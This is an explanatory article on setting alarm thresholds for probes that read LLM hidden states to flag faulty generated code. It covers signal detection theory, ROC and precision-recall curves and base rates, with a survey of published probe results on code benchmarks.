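# Setting thresholds for probe-based error alarms on AI-generated code: signal detection theory, base rates and alarm fatigue

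## What a probe alarm on generated code is, and the decision it requires

A probe-based error alarm warns a developer that code from a large language model probably contains a fault, meaning a defect the developer would want to fix. The alarm uses a probe, a small classifier that turns numbers from inside the model into a score for how likely the code is to be faulty. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the alarm goes off. If the threshold is low, developers spend much of their day rereading code that works, but if it is high, faulty code reaches the product without a warning.

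Choosing a good threshold requires knowing something about the probe, how common faults are, how much harm false alarms and missed faults do, and how people respond after many false alarms. The evidence is scattered. Researchers test probes on benchmark problems rather than with working developers, and much of the evidence on how people react to alarms comes from hospitals and older kinds of software warning.

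### From a request to a score

Suppose a developer wants a function that adds up the odd numbers sitting at even positions in a list, and a model writes this:

```python
def add_odds(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the even positions are 0, 2, 4 and so on. The loop starts at 1 and visits 1, 3 and 5 instead, so the code is wrong even though it runs and reads naturally. The task comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with tests, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues released in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The function is a lightly edited version of a model's failed attempt, which Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues use as an illustration in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation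 of Code Correctness* (2026).

The model's confidence does not reveal the mistake in this case. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) found that the open model CodeLlama 7B was more likely to produce the wrong loop than the correct program. Prompting the model to state its confidence in words worked no better. This is a reason to examine what the model computes before it produces its output.

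A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list from its previous version and information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-4B, the small model in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so a function of 50 tokens produces 1,800 hidden states, or about 4.6 million numbers. If these numbers contain information about an error at all, such as a loop that starts in the wrong place, it is spread across many of them rather than held in a single one.

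Linear probes are a way of looking for it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced them for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers: they take a reading at one place and leave the network as it was. For a yes-or-no property such as "faulty", the probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

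Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b and applying the function σ gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose, unrealistically, that a hidden state held only three numbers, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, and that the weights were 1.5, −0.5 and 2, with b at −2. The products are 1.2, 0.6 and 1.0, which add up to 2.8. Adding b gives 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. If that is the score of the faulty loop, the developer gets an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.8.

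The probe's weights come from examples with known answers. Di Cicco ran Qwen3-4B on 444 competition-style problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, saved one hidden state per problem, ran each program against the problem's unit tests, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which programs passed. Once fitted, the probe can score new code without tests. Scoring also takes little extra compute, because the probe reuses numbers that the model computes anyway (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*). Whoever runs the probe needs access to the hidden states, which in practice requires an open-weight model or the cooperation of the company that serves the model.

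Researchers differ in which hidden state they read and what kind of classifier they use. Di Cicco reads the state at the last token of the prompt, so an alarm could in principle sound before the model writes any code. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, read it at the last token the model generates, and their probe is a small neural network with two hidden layers rather than a linear classifier. Campos and colleagues show the finished program to the model again, ask whether it is correct, and read the state from which the model would generate its answer.

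Researchers also define "faulty" in different ways. Bui and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes every test. *LPASS* (2025) uses linear probes to detect security vulnerabilities, which a program can have even if it passes all its tests. Many probes give the probability that code is *correct*, so a low score should trigger the alarm. For consistency, a high score here always means "probably faulty".

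### What an alarm gives the developer to go on

In one of the HumanEval task's worked cases, the input is the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and the correct answer is 12, the sum of the odd numbers at positions 0 and 2. The faulty loop returns 1. Unless the test itself is wrong, this failure shows that the code is incorrect. The developer has the input, the expected result and the actual result, and can rerun the case in a second.

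Static analysis, by contrast, inspects code without running it and reports a line and the rule that the line appears to break, for example by using a variable before giving it a value. Static analysers raise many false alarms, but the developer can at least compare the line with the rule. A general-purpose analyser would probably find nothing wrong with the loop above, because the code breaks no rule of Python and only someone who knows the request can see the error.

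A probe alarm on the same function consists of the number 0.69. It includes no failing input or broken rule, so the developer has to find the evidence by reading the code against the request or writing a test. A false alarm is hard to dismiss because a developer who looks for ten minutes and finds nothing can't tell whether the code is correct or the fault is well hidden.

The probe can score code even when there are no tests or specifications to check it against. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, notes that these are often incomplete or missing in real projects. Campos and colleagues see the score as a signal that takes little computation and could be used to decide when to run more demanding checks, without replacing them. That seems the right way to treat an alarm, as a reason to check one piece of code before another. The probe still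 inherits the weaknesses of tests, because it was trained on test results, and faulty programs that passed a thin test suite were labeled correct in its training data.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Measuring how often alarms are right requires choosing an alarm unit, the piece of work that is either flagged or not flagged as a whole: a line, a function, a code change, or an AI agent's entire task. The numbers depend heavily on this choice. Klassert had the model Qwen3-Coder write ten solutions to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and 42% of the responses that contained a program failed at least one test. A second model then repaired the failed programs where it could, and Klassert marked the lines that the repairs touched. By that measure, about 14% of lines were faulty. Smaller units also create more opportunities for false alarms. If an alarm goes off wrongly on 5% of sound lines,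 a sound program of 18 lines, about the average length in Klassert's data, will produce 0.9 false alarms on average.

The example below uses 1,000 code changes, with each change as the unit. Its figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Change is faulty | Change is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 hits | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 misses | 810 correct silences | 830 |
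| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The change with the faulty loop belongs in the left-hand column wherever the threshold is set, but the threshold determines whether it counts as a hit or a miss.

The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that raise an alarm, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that raise an alarm, 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real fault, 80 out of 170, or 47%. Its denominator is the total of the top row, while the denominators of the hit rate and false-alarm rate are column totals. The base rate is the share of all changes that are faulty, whether or not they raise an alarm, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

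People easily confuse these rates. A false-alarm rate of 10% sounds as though one alarm in ten is false, but in the table more than half are. Developers see only the top row, the alarms, so precision is the rate they experience. Unlike the other two rates, it depends on the base rate. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives a medical example of a test with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If half of the people tested are ill, 82% of the positive results are right. If 5% are ill, 19% are right.

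The base rate depends on the model and the task. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which single attempts by their 2021 model Codex failed 10%, 83% (the odd-numbers task) and 99.5% of the time. In a study, the base rate also depends on how researchers choose the sample. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* makes this point about clinical research, where investigators set the proportion of sick people by deciding whom to enrol, and the same applies to benchmarks. In Di Cicco's data, 266 of 444 first attempts failed, a base rate of 60%, and precision computed on such a set would be a poor guide to precision on a team's own repository.

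### Why the threshold is a policy

Training a probe produces w and b, which rank pieces of code from least to most suspicious, but it doesn't set the alarm threshold. The team has to choose the threshold based on how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more fault. A team that maintains a payment system and a team that writes throwaway scripts could get the same scores from the same probe and have good reason to choose different thresholds.

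Medical researchers have already had this argument. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists among its myths the belief that the threshold is part of the model. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model and the patients are the same in every row, and only the threshold changes.

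| Threshold on estimated risk | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 39% | 64% |
| 31% | 88% | 15% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% | 10% | 85% |

At a threshold of 50%, the model misses about a quarter of the cancers. At 6%, it misses one in fifty but flags four in ten of the women whose tumours are benign. These rates can be calculated, but choosing a threshold also requires someone to judge whether the extra missed cancers or the extra false alarms are worse.

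A cut-off of 0.5 is nevertheless very common, mainly because software supplies it. The standard prediction function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has 0.5 built in. The library's own documentation, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, describes such rules as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases" and gives an insurance example in which the best threshold was around 0.02. When the event is uncommon, the default can miss most cases. In *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification*, a study of patients after hip surgery, a cut-off of 0.5 identified 12.8% of those who died within a year. Lowering it to 0.34 raised that to 51.7%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 25%.

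A threshold of 0.5 minimizes total harm if the scores are accurate probabilities and a miss is exactly as harmful as a false alarm. Wynants and colleagues consider it rarely appropriate in medicine to treat the two errors as equally harmful, and there is little apparent reason to treat a missed fault and an unnecessary review that way in software. In their data, even the threshold with the fewest errors overall was 31% for ADNEX.

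A more mechanical reason to distrust a logistic probe's score is that it depends on the mix of examples in training. The score exceeds 0.8 when w·h + b exceeds 1.39, and it exceeds 0.5 when w·h + b exceeds 0. Moving the threshold therefore has the same effect as changing the constant b, which depends on the training mix. Suppose the faulty loop's score of 0.69 came from a probe whose training set, like Di Cicco's, was 60% failures. If the probe were retrained on similar code with 10% failures, in the ideal case b would fall by about 2.6 and the score would drop to 0.14. The loop would then pass a threshold of 0.5, even though its code and hidden state were unchanged.

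A hit rate or a precision figure therefore means little without the threshold used to calculate it. Wynants and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as 'the' sensitivity of a risk model". The same objection applies to probe studies. Klassert, for instance, computes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single number, at a fixed, untuned threshold of 0.5. That is a reasonable convention for comparing probes, but no development team chose that threshold, and the score describes only one of the many alarm systems that could be built on the same probe.

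## Separating ability and threshold: signal detection theory and the ROC curve

The share of cases that an alarm gets right depends on both how well the probe ranks faulty code above sound code and where the team set the threshold. It is also misleading when faults are uncommon. In the example of 1,000 code changes, the alarm is right on 890 (80 hits and 810 correct silences), or 89%, but an alarm that never sounds would be right on 900. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) recounts an early case of this problem in weather forecasting. Finley used the percentage of correct forecasts to evaluate tornado prediction in 1884, and Gilbert pointed out a year later that a forecaster with no skill could score highly on that measure.

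Signal detection theory measures ability and threshold separately. It began in electronics, where Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer who receives a varying voltage should decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. The work came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended it into a general theory of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli, and their 1966 book became the classic text. Swets (1988), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, later used the method to compare the accuracy of medical imaging, materials testing, weather forecasting and document retrieval on one scale.

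A probe alarm has the same structure as the voltage problem. Correct code is the noise, a fault is the signal, and the probe's score is the measurement used to decide between them.

### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose a team records the probe's scores for a large number of functions, some faulty and some sound. The faulty ones tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. The simplest version of the theory assumes that each group's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that both distributions have the same standard deviation. A logistic probe's final score can't be exactly normal, because it always lies between 0 and 1. The assumption is more plausible for w·h + b, the number the probe computes before applying σ.

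The theory then rescales the scores so that sound code averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation. On this scale, faulty code averages d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and the threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is z.

For example, suppose w·h + b averages −2.2 for sound functions, with a standard deviation of 2. The faulty loop's w·h + b value was 0.8, which is 3 above that average, or 1.5 standard deviations (z = 1.5). The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 on the final score correspond to w·h + b values of 0 and 1.39, or z = 1.1 and z = 1.79, so the loop lies between them.

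Two formulas give the rates:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z)

hit rate = Φ(d′ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Sound scores follow that distribution in the new units, so the false-alarm rate, which is the share of them above the threshold, is 1 − Φ(z). Faulty scores follow the same curve moved up by d′, so the threshold is z − d′ standard deviations above their average. The hit rate is therefore 1 − Φ(z − d′), which equals Φ(d′ − z) because the curve is symmetric. If d′ is 1.81, the threshold of 0.5 gives a false-alarm rate of 14% and a hit rate of 76%, and the threshold of 0.8 gives 4% and 51%.

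The formulas also work in reverse, so one pair of observed rates is enough to estimate d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. For the 1,000 code changes, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.

This distinguishes a better detector from one that just raises alarms more readily. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, imagine a mammography test that raises an alarm when the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%. It detects 80% of cancers and has a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these rates to 95% and 50%. Applying the formula to these rates gives a d′ of 1.68 at the first threshold and 1.64 at the second, so the test's ability to detect cancer is practically the same at both.

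The estimate breaks down if a test set contains no false alarms, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a common correction, which is to add half a case to both the false alarms and the correct silences. Twenty sound functions can establish little about rare events, and if none of them raises an alarm, the corrected false-alarm rate is still 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%.

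### Tracing the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. At a very high threshold there are almost no alarms of either kind, so the point lies at the lower left. As the threshold falls, both rates rise and the point moves up and to the right, until every function triggers an alarm. The curve's name goes back to the theory's origin in signal receivers.

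A probe with d′ = 0 can't separate the groups, so its curve is the straight diagonal on which the two rates are equal. As d′ increases, the curve bows further towards the upper left corner, where every fault raises an alarm and no sound code does. Once training has fixed a probe's curve, choosing a threshold selects a point on it. For example, the three thresholds for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX correspond to three points on one curve.

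The slope of the curve at the chosen point is the number of percentage points of hit rate that the team gains for one more percentage point of false-alarm rate. It also equals the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a score at the threshold is among faulty units than among sound ones. For a probe with d′ = 1.81, the slope falls from about 13 at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 3.8 at 5% and 2.0 at 10%. Swets and colleagues use the slope as their measure of the threshold and put the values seen in practice between about 5, which is strict, and 1/5, which is lenient, so a 1% false-alarm rate would be unusually strict for this probe. The best slope depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is.

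### The area under the curve

The most common summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, the AUC. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty unit has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one.

For example, suppose three faulty functions score 0.90, 0.69 (the loop) and 0.40, and four sound functions score 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. There are twelve pairs of one faulty and one sound function. The function at 0.90 outscores all four sound ones, the loop outscores three, and the function at 0.40 outscores two. The faulty function therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, a proportion of 0.75.

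As the threshold is lowered, the curve rises by one third each time the threshold passes a faulty function's score. These rises divide the area under the curve into three horizontal strips of equal height. Each strip extends from the false-alarm rate at that threshold to the right-hand edge, so its length is the share of sound functions that score lower than the faulty one. The lengths are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the area is their average, again 0.75. The same argument works with any number of functions and any shape of distribution, and Landy gives the version for continuous curves.

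With two equal normal distributions, the area follows directly from d′. Subtract the score of a random sound unit from the score of a random faulty one. The difference has an average of d′. Its variance is 2, because each score contributes a variance of 1, so its standard deviation is √2. The faulty unit wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

An AUC of 0.90 therefore corresponds to d′ = 1.81, and an AUC of 0.70 to d′ = 0.74. The table gives the resulting hit rates.

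| False-alarm rate | Threshold z | Hit rate with AUC 0.90 | Hit rate with AUC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 30% | 6% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 57% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 70% | 29% |

A probe with a high AUC can still miss most faults when the false-alarm rate is kept low. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 misses 70% of faults, and the probe with an AUC of 0.70 misses 94%. To reach a hit rate of 70%, the stronger probe must raise an alarm on 10% of sound code and the weaker one on 41%.

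In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) built two alarm systems for a laboratory task in which half of the products were faulty. They set the threshold midway between the average signal values for faulty and intact products. One system needed a d′ of 2.6 (an AUC of 0.97) for 90% of its alarms to be correct, and the other needed a d′ of 1.05 (an AUC of 0.77) for 70%. These percentages hold only for a base rate of one half.

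### Equal areas, different alarms

The AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Half of the graph therefore describes alarms that go off on at least half of all sound code, which few developers would keep. For the probe with an AUC of 0.90, false-alarm rates above 10% account for about 94% of the area. A probe's AUC can therefore rise because the probe improves at thresholds that no team would use.

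This matters most when faulty and sound scores have different spreads. There is no strong reason to expect equal ones. Sound functions might resemble each other in the probe's direction while faults range from the glaring to the nearly invisible, or the reverse might hold. Let m be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the sound scores, and let s be the spread of the faulty scores relative to the sound ones. The formulas become

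hit rate = Φ((m − z)/s) and AUC = Φ(m/√(1 + s²))

Each probe in the next table has an AUC of exactly 0.90. Only s differs, with m adjusted to keep the area the same.

| Spread of faulty scores relative to sound scores | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | at 5% | at 10% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 12% | 44% | 65% | 99% |
| Equal | 30% | 57% | 70% | 97% |
| Double | 61% | 73% | 79% | 92% |

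At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe whose scores for faulty code are widely spread catches five times as many faults as the probe for which those scores are narrowly spread, but at 50% it catches fewer. You can't tell from the AUC that their ROC curves cross.

Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected ROC curves from perception experiments, medicine, weather forecasting, document retrieval, aptitude tests and lie detection, and replotted them with both rates converted by Φ⁻¹. On these axes, two normal distributions give a straight line whose slope is the spread of the "sound" scores divided by the spread of the "faulty" ones. Straight lines fitted most of the curves well, with slopes generally between 0.5 and 1.5, the same range as in the table. The slope was about 0.5 for radiologists reading radionuclide brain scans, 0.97 for Chicago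 rain forecasts, and mostly 1.0 to 1.3 for document searches.

With unequal spreads, d′ varies with the threshold. Swets gives an example in which the value calculated from a single point runs from about 2.7 at one end of the curve to about 1.3 at the other. The d′ calculated from ADNEX's published rates varies less, from 1.99 at the 50% threshold to 2.21 at 31% and 2.33 at 6%, for the same model and the same patients. Someone who saw only the first and last values might conclude that lowering the threshold had improved the model. A d′ from one operating point is best treated as a rough figure unless the spreads are known to be similar.

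If scores for faulty code are more widely spread than scores for sound code, an extremely low score, like a very high one, is more likely to come from a faulty unit than from a sound one. Landy points out that the ideal rule would therefore raise an alarm at both ends. For the probe with double spread in the table, the lower cut-off would lie 3.3 standard deviations below the average for sound code. Almost no scores of either kind fall that low, so one threshold is enough in practice.

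For a team that knows roughly how many false alarms it can accept, a better summary is the partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false-alarm rates. Dividing the area between 0 and 10% by the width of that range gives the average hit rate within it. This is about 40%, 53% and 71% for the three probes in the table, a difference that the full AUC concealed, compared with 5% for a useless probe. However, someone has to choose the range, and results aren't comparable between studies that use different ranges or rescale the area differently. The full AUC is better for comparing probes or layers before anyone knows how the alarm will be used. Once a team has chosen a false-alarm rate, the hit rate at that rate is more informative than any area.

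### Precision-recall curves

Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on how common faults are, so a curve measured on one dataset applies easily to another, provided that the faulty and sound code in each are of a similar kind. The ROC curve does not show precision. A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against the hit rate, or recall, on the horizontal axis for the same thresholds.

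The probe with an AUC of 0.90 and equal spreads can be set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a benchmark where 60% of programs are faulty, as in Di Cicco's data, 94% of its alarms would then be right. In a repository where 10% of changes are faulty, 56% of its alarms would be right. Its ROC curve is the same in both places, but its precision-recall curve is much lower in the repository.

The area under a precision-recall curve (AUPR) needs more care than the AUC because a useless probe scores the base rate rather than 0.5. An AUPR of 0.60 would be worthless on the benchmark but respectable in the repository. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) therefore divide AUPR by the base rate in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, which uses linear probes to detect incorrect tool calls (structured requests from a language model to other software). This normalized figure was about 2 higher on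 average for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with around 8 billion.

Dividing AUPR by the base rate doesn't entirely remove the base rate's influence. AUPR can't exceed 1, so the normalized figure can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. The smaller models got about 15% of their calls wrong, which limits the figure to about 7, while the larger ones got about 11% wrong, which limits it to about 9. This higher limit may explain part of the larger models' advantage. However, their AUC was also about 0.06 higher, and the maximum AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so the probes on larger models probably were better.

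A precision-recall curve is more useful for judging what an alarm will be like to work with if the test data contain faults at about the rate the team expects. If the data come from a benchmark with a very different base rate, the ROC curve is the safer starting point, and the team can calculate precision from it for its own base rate.

### When the scores are not normal

The arithmetic above is based on bell curves, but a probe's scores could be skewed, or have two humps if some faults are easy to recognize and others leave almost no trace in the hidden state.

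As Swets notes, the formulas need only some order-preserving rescaling of the scores that makes both distributions normal at once. Such a rescaling leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. For example, w·h + b and the final score between 0 and 1 give the same curve, although their distributions have very different shapes. The formulas would still fail if nearly undetectable faults formed their own hump in the score distribution, because no rescaling could separate those faults from sound code.

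A team also doesn't need the formulas to measure a probe it already has. It can sort the scores of labelled units, move the threshold past them one at a time, and count hits and false alarms, as in the example with seven functions. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, show that the AUC can be interpreted as the chance of ranking a pair correctly whatever the shape of the distributions. They add that scores from regression equations, such as those a logistic probe produces, need not be normally distributed, but are fine-grained enough that the empirical curve can be used without curve fitting.

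In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The area under the ROC curve was 0.893 when counted directly and 0.911 under a fitted normal model. That difference is smaller than the standard error of the direct count, 0.032, so the choice of method mattered less than chance variation in the sample of patients.

The equal-variance formulas also match results from real probes well, considering that they have only one parameter. Yeats and colleagues measured probes' false-alarm rates at a 90% hit rate on two related 8-billion-parameter language models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 had false-alarm rates of 15% to 35%, compared with a predicted 15% to 30%. On Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, probes with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.83 had false-alarm rates of 50% to 60%, compared with a predicted 47% to 68%.

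However, the check covers only the lenient part of the curve, where most faults and many correct outputs raise an alarm. It offers little support for the hit rates of 30% and 6% in the first table, because at a false-alarm rate of 1% a modest difference in spread can halve or double the hit rate. It is also hard to measure such a low false-alarm rate by counting. The test set for the Llama model had about 225 tool calls, of which about 119 were correct, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to roughly one call. A team that wants a strict threshold needs hundreds or thousands of correct units in its test data to measure the false-alarm rate, and enough faulty ones to measure the corresponding hit rate.

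## How well probes separate faulty code from sound code

Probes have reached an AUC of about 0.90 on competition-style programming problems, but similar probes have reached only about 0.64 to 0.73 on tasks that use ordinary software libraries. Predicting how good an alarm would be from such figures is hard, partly because researchers use different measures. Some report accuracy at a fixed threshold, some report the AUC, and others count how often a probe picks the correct program out of two or four. A probe can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

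### Accuracy on single functions and in repositories

Bui and colleagues tested their probe, OPENIA, on five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten solutions per task, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each model to predict which solutions would pass all their tests. When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, the probes classified 73% to 79% of solutions correctly. Classifiers that read only the program text, built on the small models CodeBERT and CodeT5+, were correct on 64% to 75%, so much of what the probe detects may be visible in the code itself. When the researchers trained the probes on MBPP, a set of short, beginner-level tasks, and tested them on HumanEval, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%.

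Two of the probes trained on MBPP were less accurate on HumanEval than an alarm that never sounded. Because 73% of Magicoder-7B's HumanEval solutions were correct, a silent alarm would have been right 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the probe. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the figures were 79% and 65%. The threshold may partly explain this. About 36% of these two models' MBPP solutions failed, but only 27% and 21% of their HumanEval solutions did, so a threshold that suited the training data would raise too many alarms on the test data. The accuracy figures alone can't show how much of the loss comes from the threshold and how much from poor ranking.

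Bui and colleagues also used DevEval, a benchmark of 1,825 tasks in which the model adds code to an existing project. Accuracy was 75% to 86%. This apparent improvement on harder material may partly reflect the high share of faulty solutions, since labelling every solution faulty would be right more than half the time.

| Model | Share of DevEval solutions that failed | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
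| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 88% | 86% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 75% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 80% | 81% |
| Code Llama 13B | 84% | 81% |
| Magicoder-7B | 76% | 77% |

An accuracy of 75% makes the probes look much better than they were, because an alarm that always sounded would have been about as accurate. The probes did have some ability to tell faulty solutions from correct ones. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, they had an F1 score of 0.73, averaged over faulty and correct solutions in proportion to their numbers, compared with about 0.64 for an alarm that always sounded.

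OPENIA always uses the hidden state at the last token in the last layer. The most informative hidden state differs between models, so OPENIA's successor, AutoProbe, takes hidden states from four token positions and a sample of layers and learns how much weight to give each one (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025, *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*). In one of the paper's examples, three models were asked to write a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. All three wrote nearly the same wrong function, which checks for a sum of two squares. OPENIA detected the fault in one of the three functions, and AutoProbe detected it in all three.

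When trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, AutoProbe correctly classified 63% to 71% of solutions across six models. It improved on OPENIA by 13 percentage points for Magicoder, but the average gain was smaller, and it did slightly worse than OPENIA for two of the other models.

AutoProbe's accuracy on security was higher, at 82% to 91%. Vu and colleagues labelled a program as secure if two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, found nothing wrong with it. The probe therefore learned to predict what the analysers would report. A team can run the analysers itself, and these accuracy figures are not evidence that the probe would catch a vulnerability the analysers miss.

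### Looking for a direction that means "correct"

Ribeiro, Spiess, Devanbu and Nadi (2025) used a different method. For each task, they took the difference between the hidden states of one correct and one faulty program, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. They tested whether the correct program scored highest among four programs for the same task, where random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correct program scored highest on 41% to 61% of HumanEval tasks and 50% to 56% of BigCodeBench tasks, which involve Python libraries such as pandas.

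The correct program in this test was always the benchmark's reference solution, and language models wrote all three faulty ones, so a direction that distinguished reference solutions from model output would score well without detecting any faults. The two kinds of program do seem to differ in ways other than correctness. Picking the program that the probed model would be most likely to write gave the correct one on only 5% to 6% of BigCodeBench tasks, far below chance.

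In a second experiment, which partly addresses this worry, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had models generate several solutions and used the direction to choose one, so reference solutions were no longer among the options. On BigCodeBench, their best variant improved on the model's direct attempt by 51% on average, compared with 32.5% for choosing at random. The direction therefore seems to carry some information about correctness, but less than the first test suggests.

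Ribeiro and colleagues later examined how much the result depends on the researchers' choices. They tried 576 configurations, combining two ways of calculating the direction, two places to read the hidden state, several prompt wordings, three sources of training data, two benchmarks and the same four models. No configuration was best throughout. The only choice that consistently improved on the original method was calculating the direction by subtracting the average hidden state of faulty programs from that of correct ones.

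Other choices that worked better on one benchmark worked worse on the other. With that better method and a plain prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for reading the last token alone. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64%. The best hidden states to use may be different for a team's own code, so the team can't assume that a published setup will work best.

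The researchers also tried to make the programs in each training pair differ only in the fault. They made small automatic changes to correct programs, such as replacing one constant with another, and kept the changed versions that failed their tests. For example, if a correct version of the odd-numbers function started its loop at 0, changing that 0 to 1 would produce the fault in the earlier example. If irrelevant differences in style had been obscuring the signal, these pairs should have produced a cleaner direction.

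On BigCodeBench, a direction trained on artificial pairs of programs told unseen pairs of the same kind apart 83.3% of the time. But on the original task of choosing one program in four, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a direction trained on ordinary faulty attempts. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had used the artificial pairs to choose the layer. Choosing it with benchmark data raised the success rate to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. On HumanEval, the loss from training on artificial pairs was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

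Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognizing a damaged copy of a program is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. That seems right, and an alarm needs the second skill, because a developer who receives generated code has no correct version to compare it with. The BigCodeBench result could also mean that the ordinary direction works partly because of differences between reference solutions and model output, which the artificial pairs removed.

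### One kind of probe on two benchmarks

Klassert provides the most useful figures for setting a threshold, because they include AUCs on two benchmarks for four models released between July and December 2025. Klassert had each model write ten solutions per problem, kept all the solutions to a problem in the same data split, and trained a probe on one hidden state from the last layer. The probe was an ensemble of decision trees, but small neural networks did about equally well, so the complexity of these probes doesn't seem to limit their performance.

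The first two columns of figures below give the AUC when training and test problems came from the same benchmark, and the last two give the AUC when they came from different benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Instruct is a version of BigCodeBench with short, informal instructions.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Instruct | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench-Instruct | Trained on BigCodeBench-Instruct, tested on LiveCodeBench |
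|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct (32B) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

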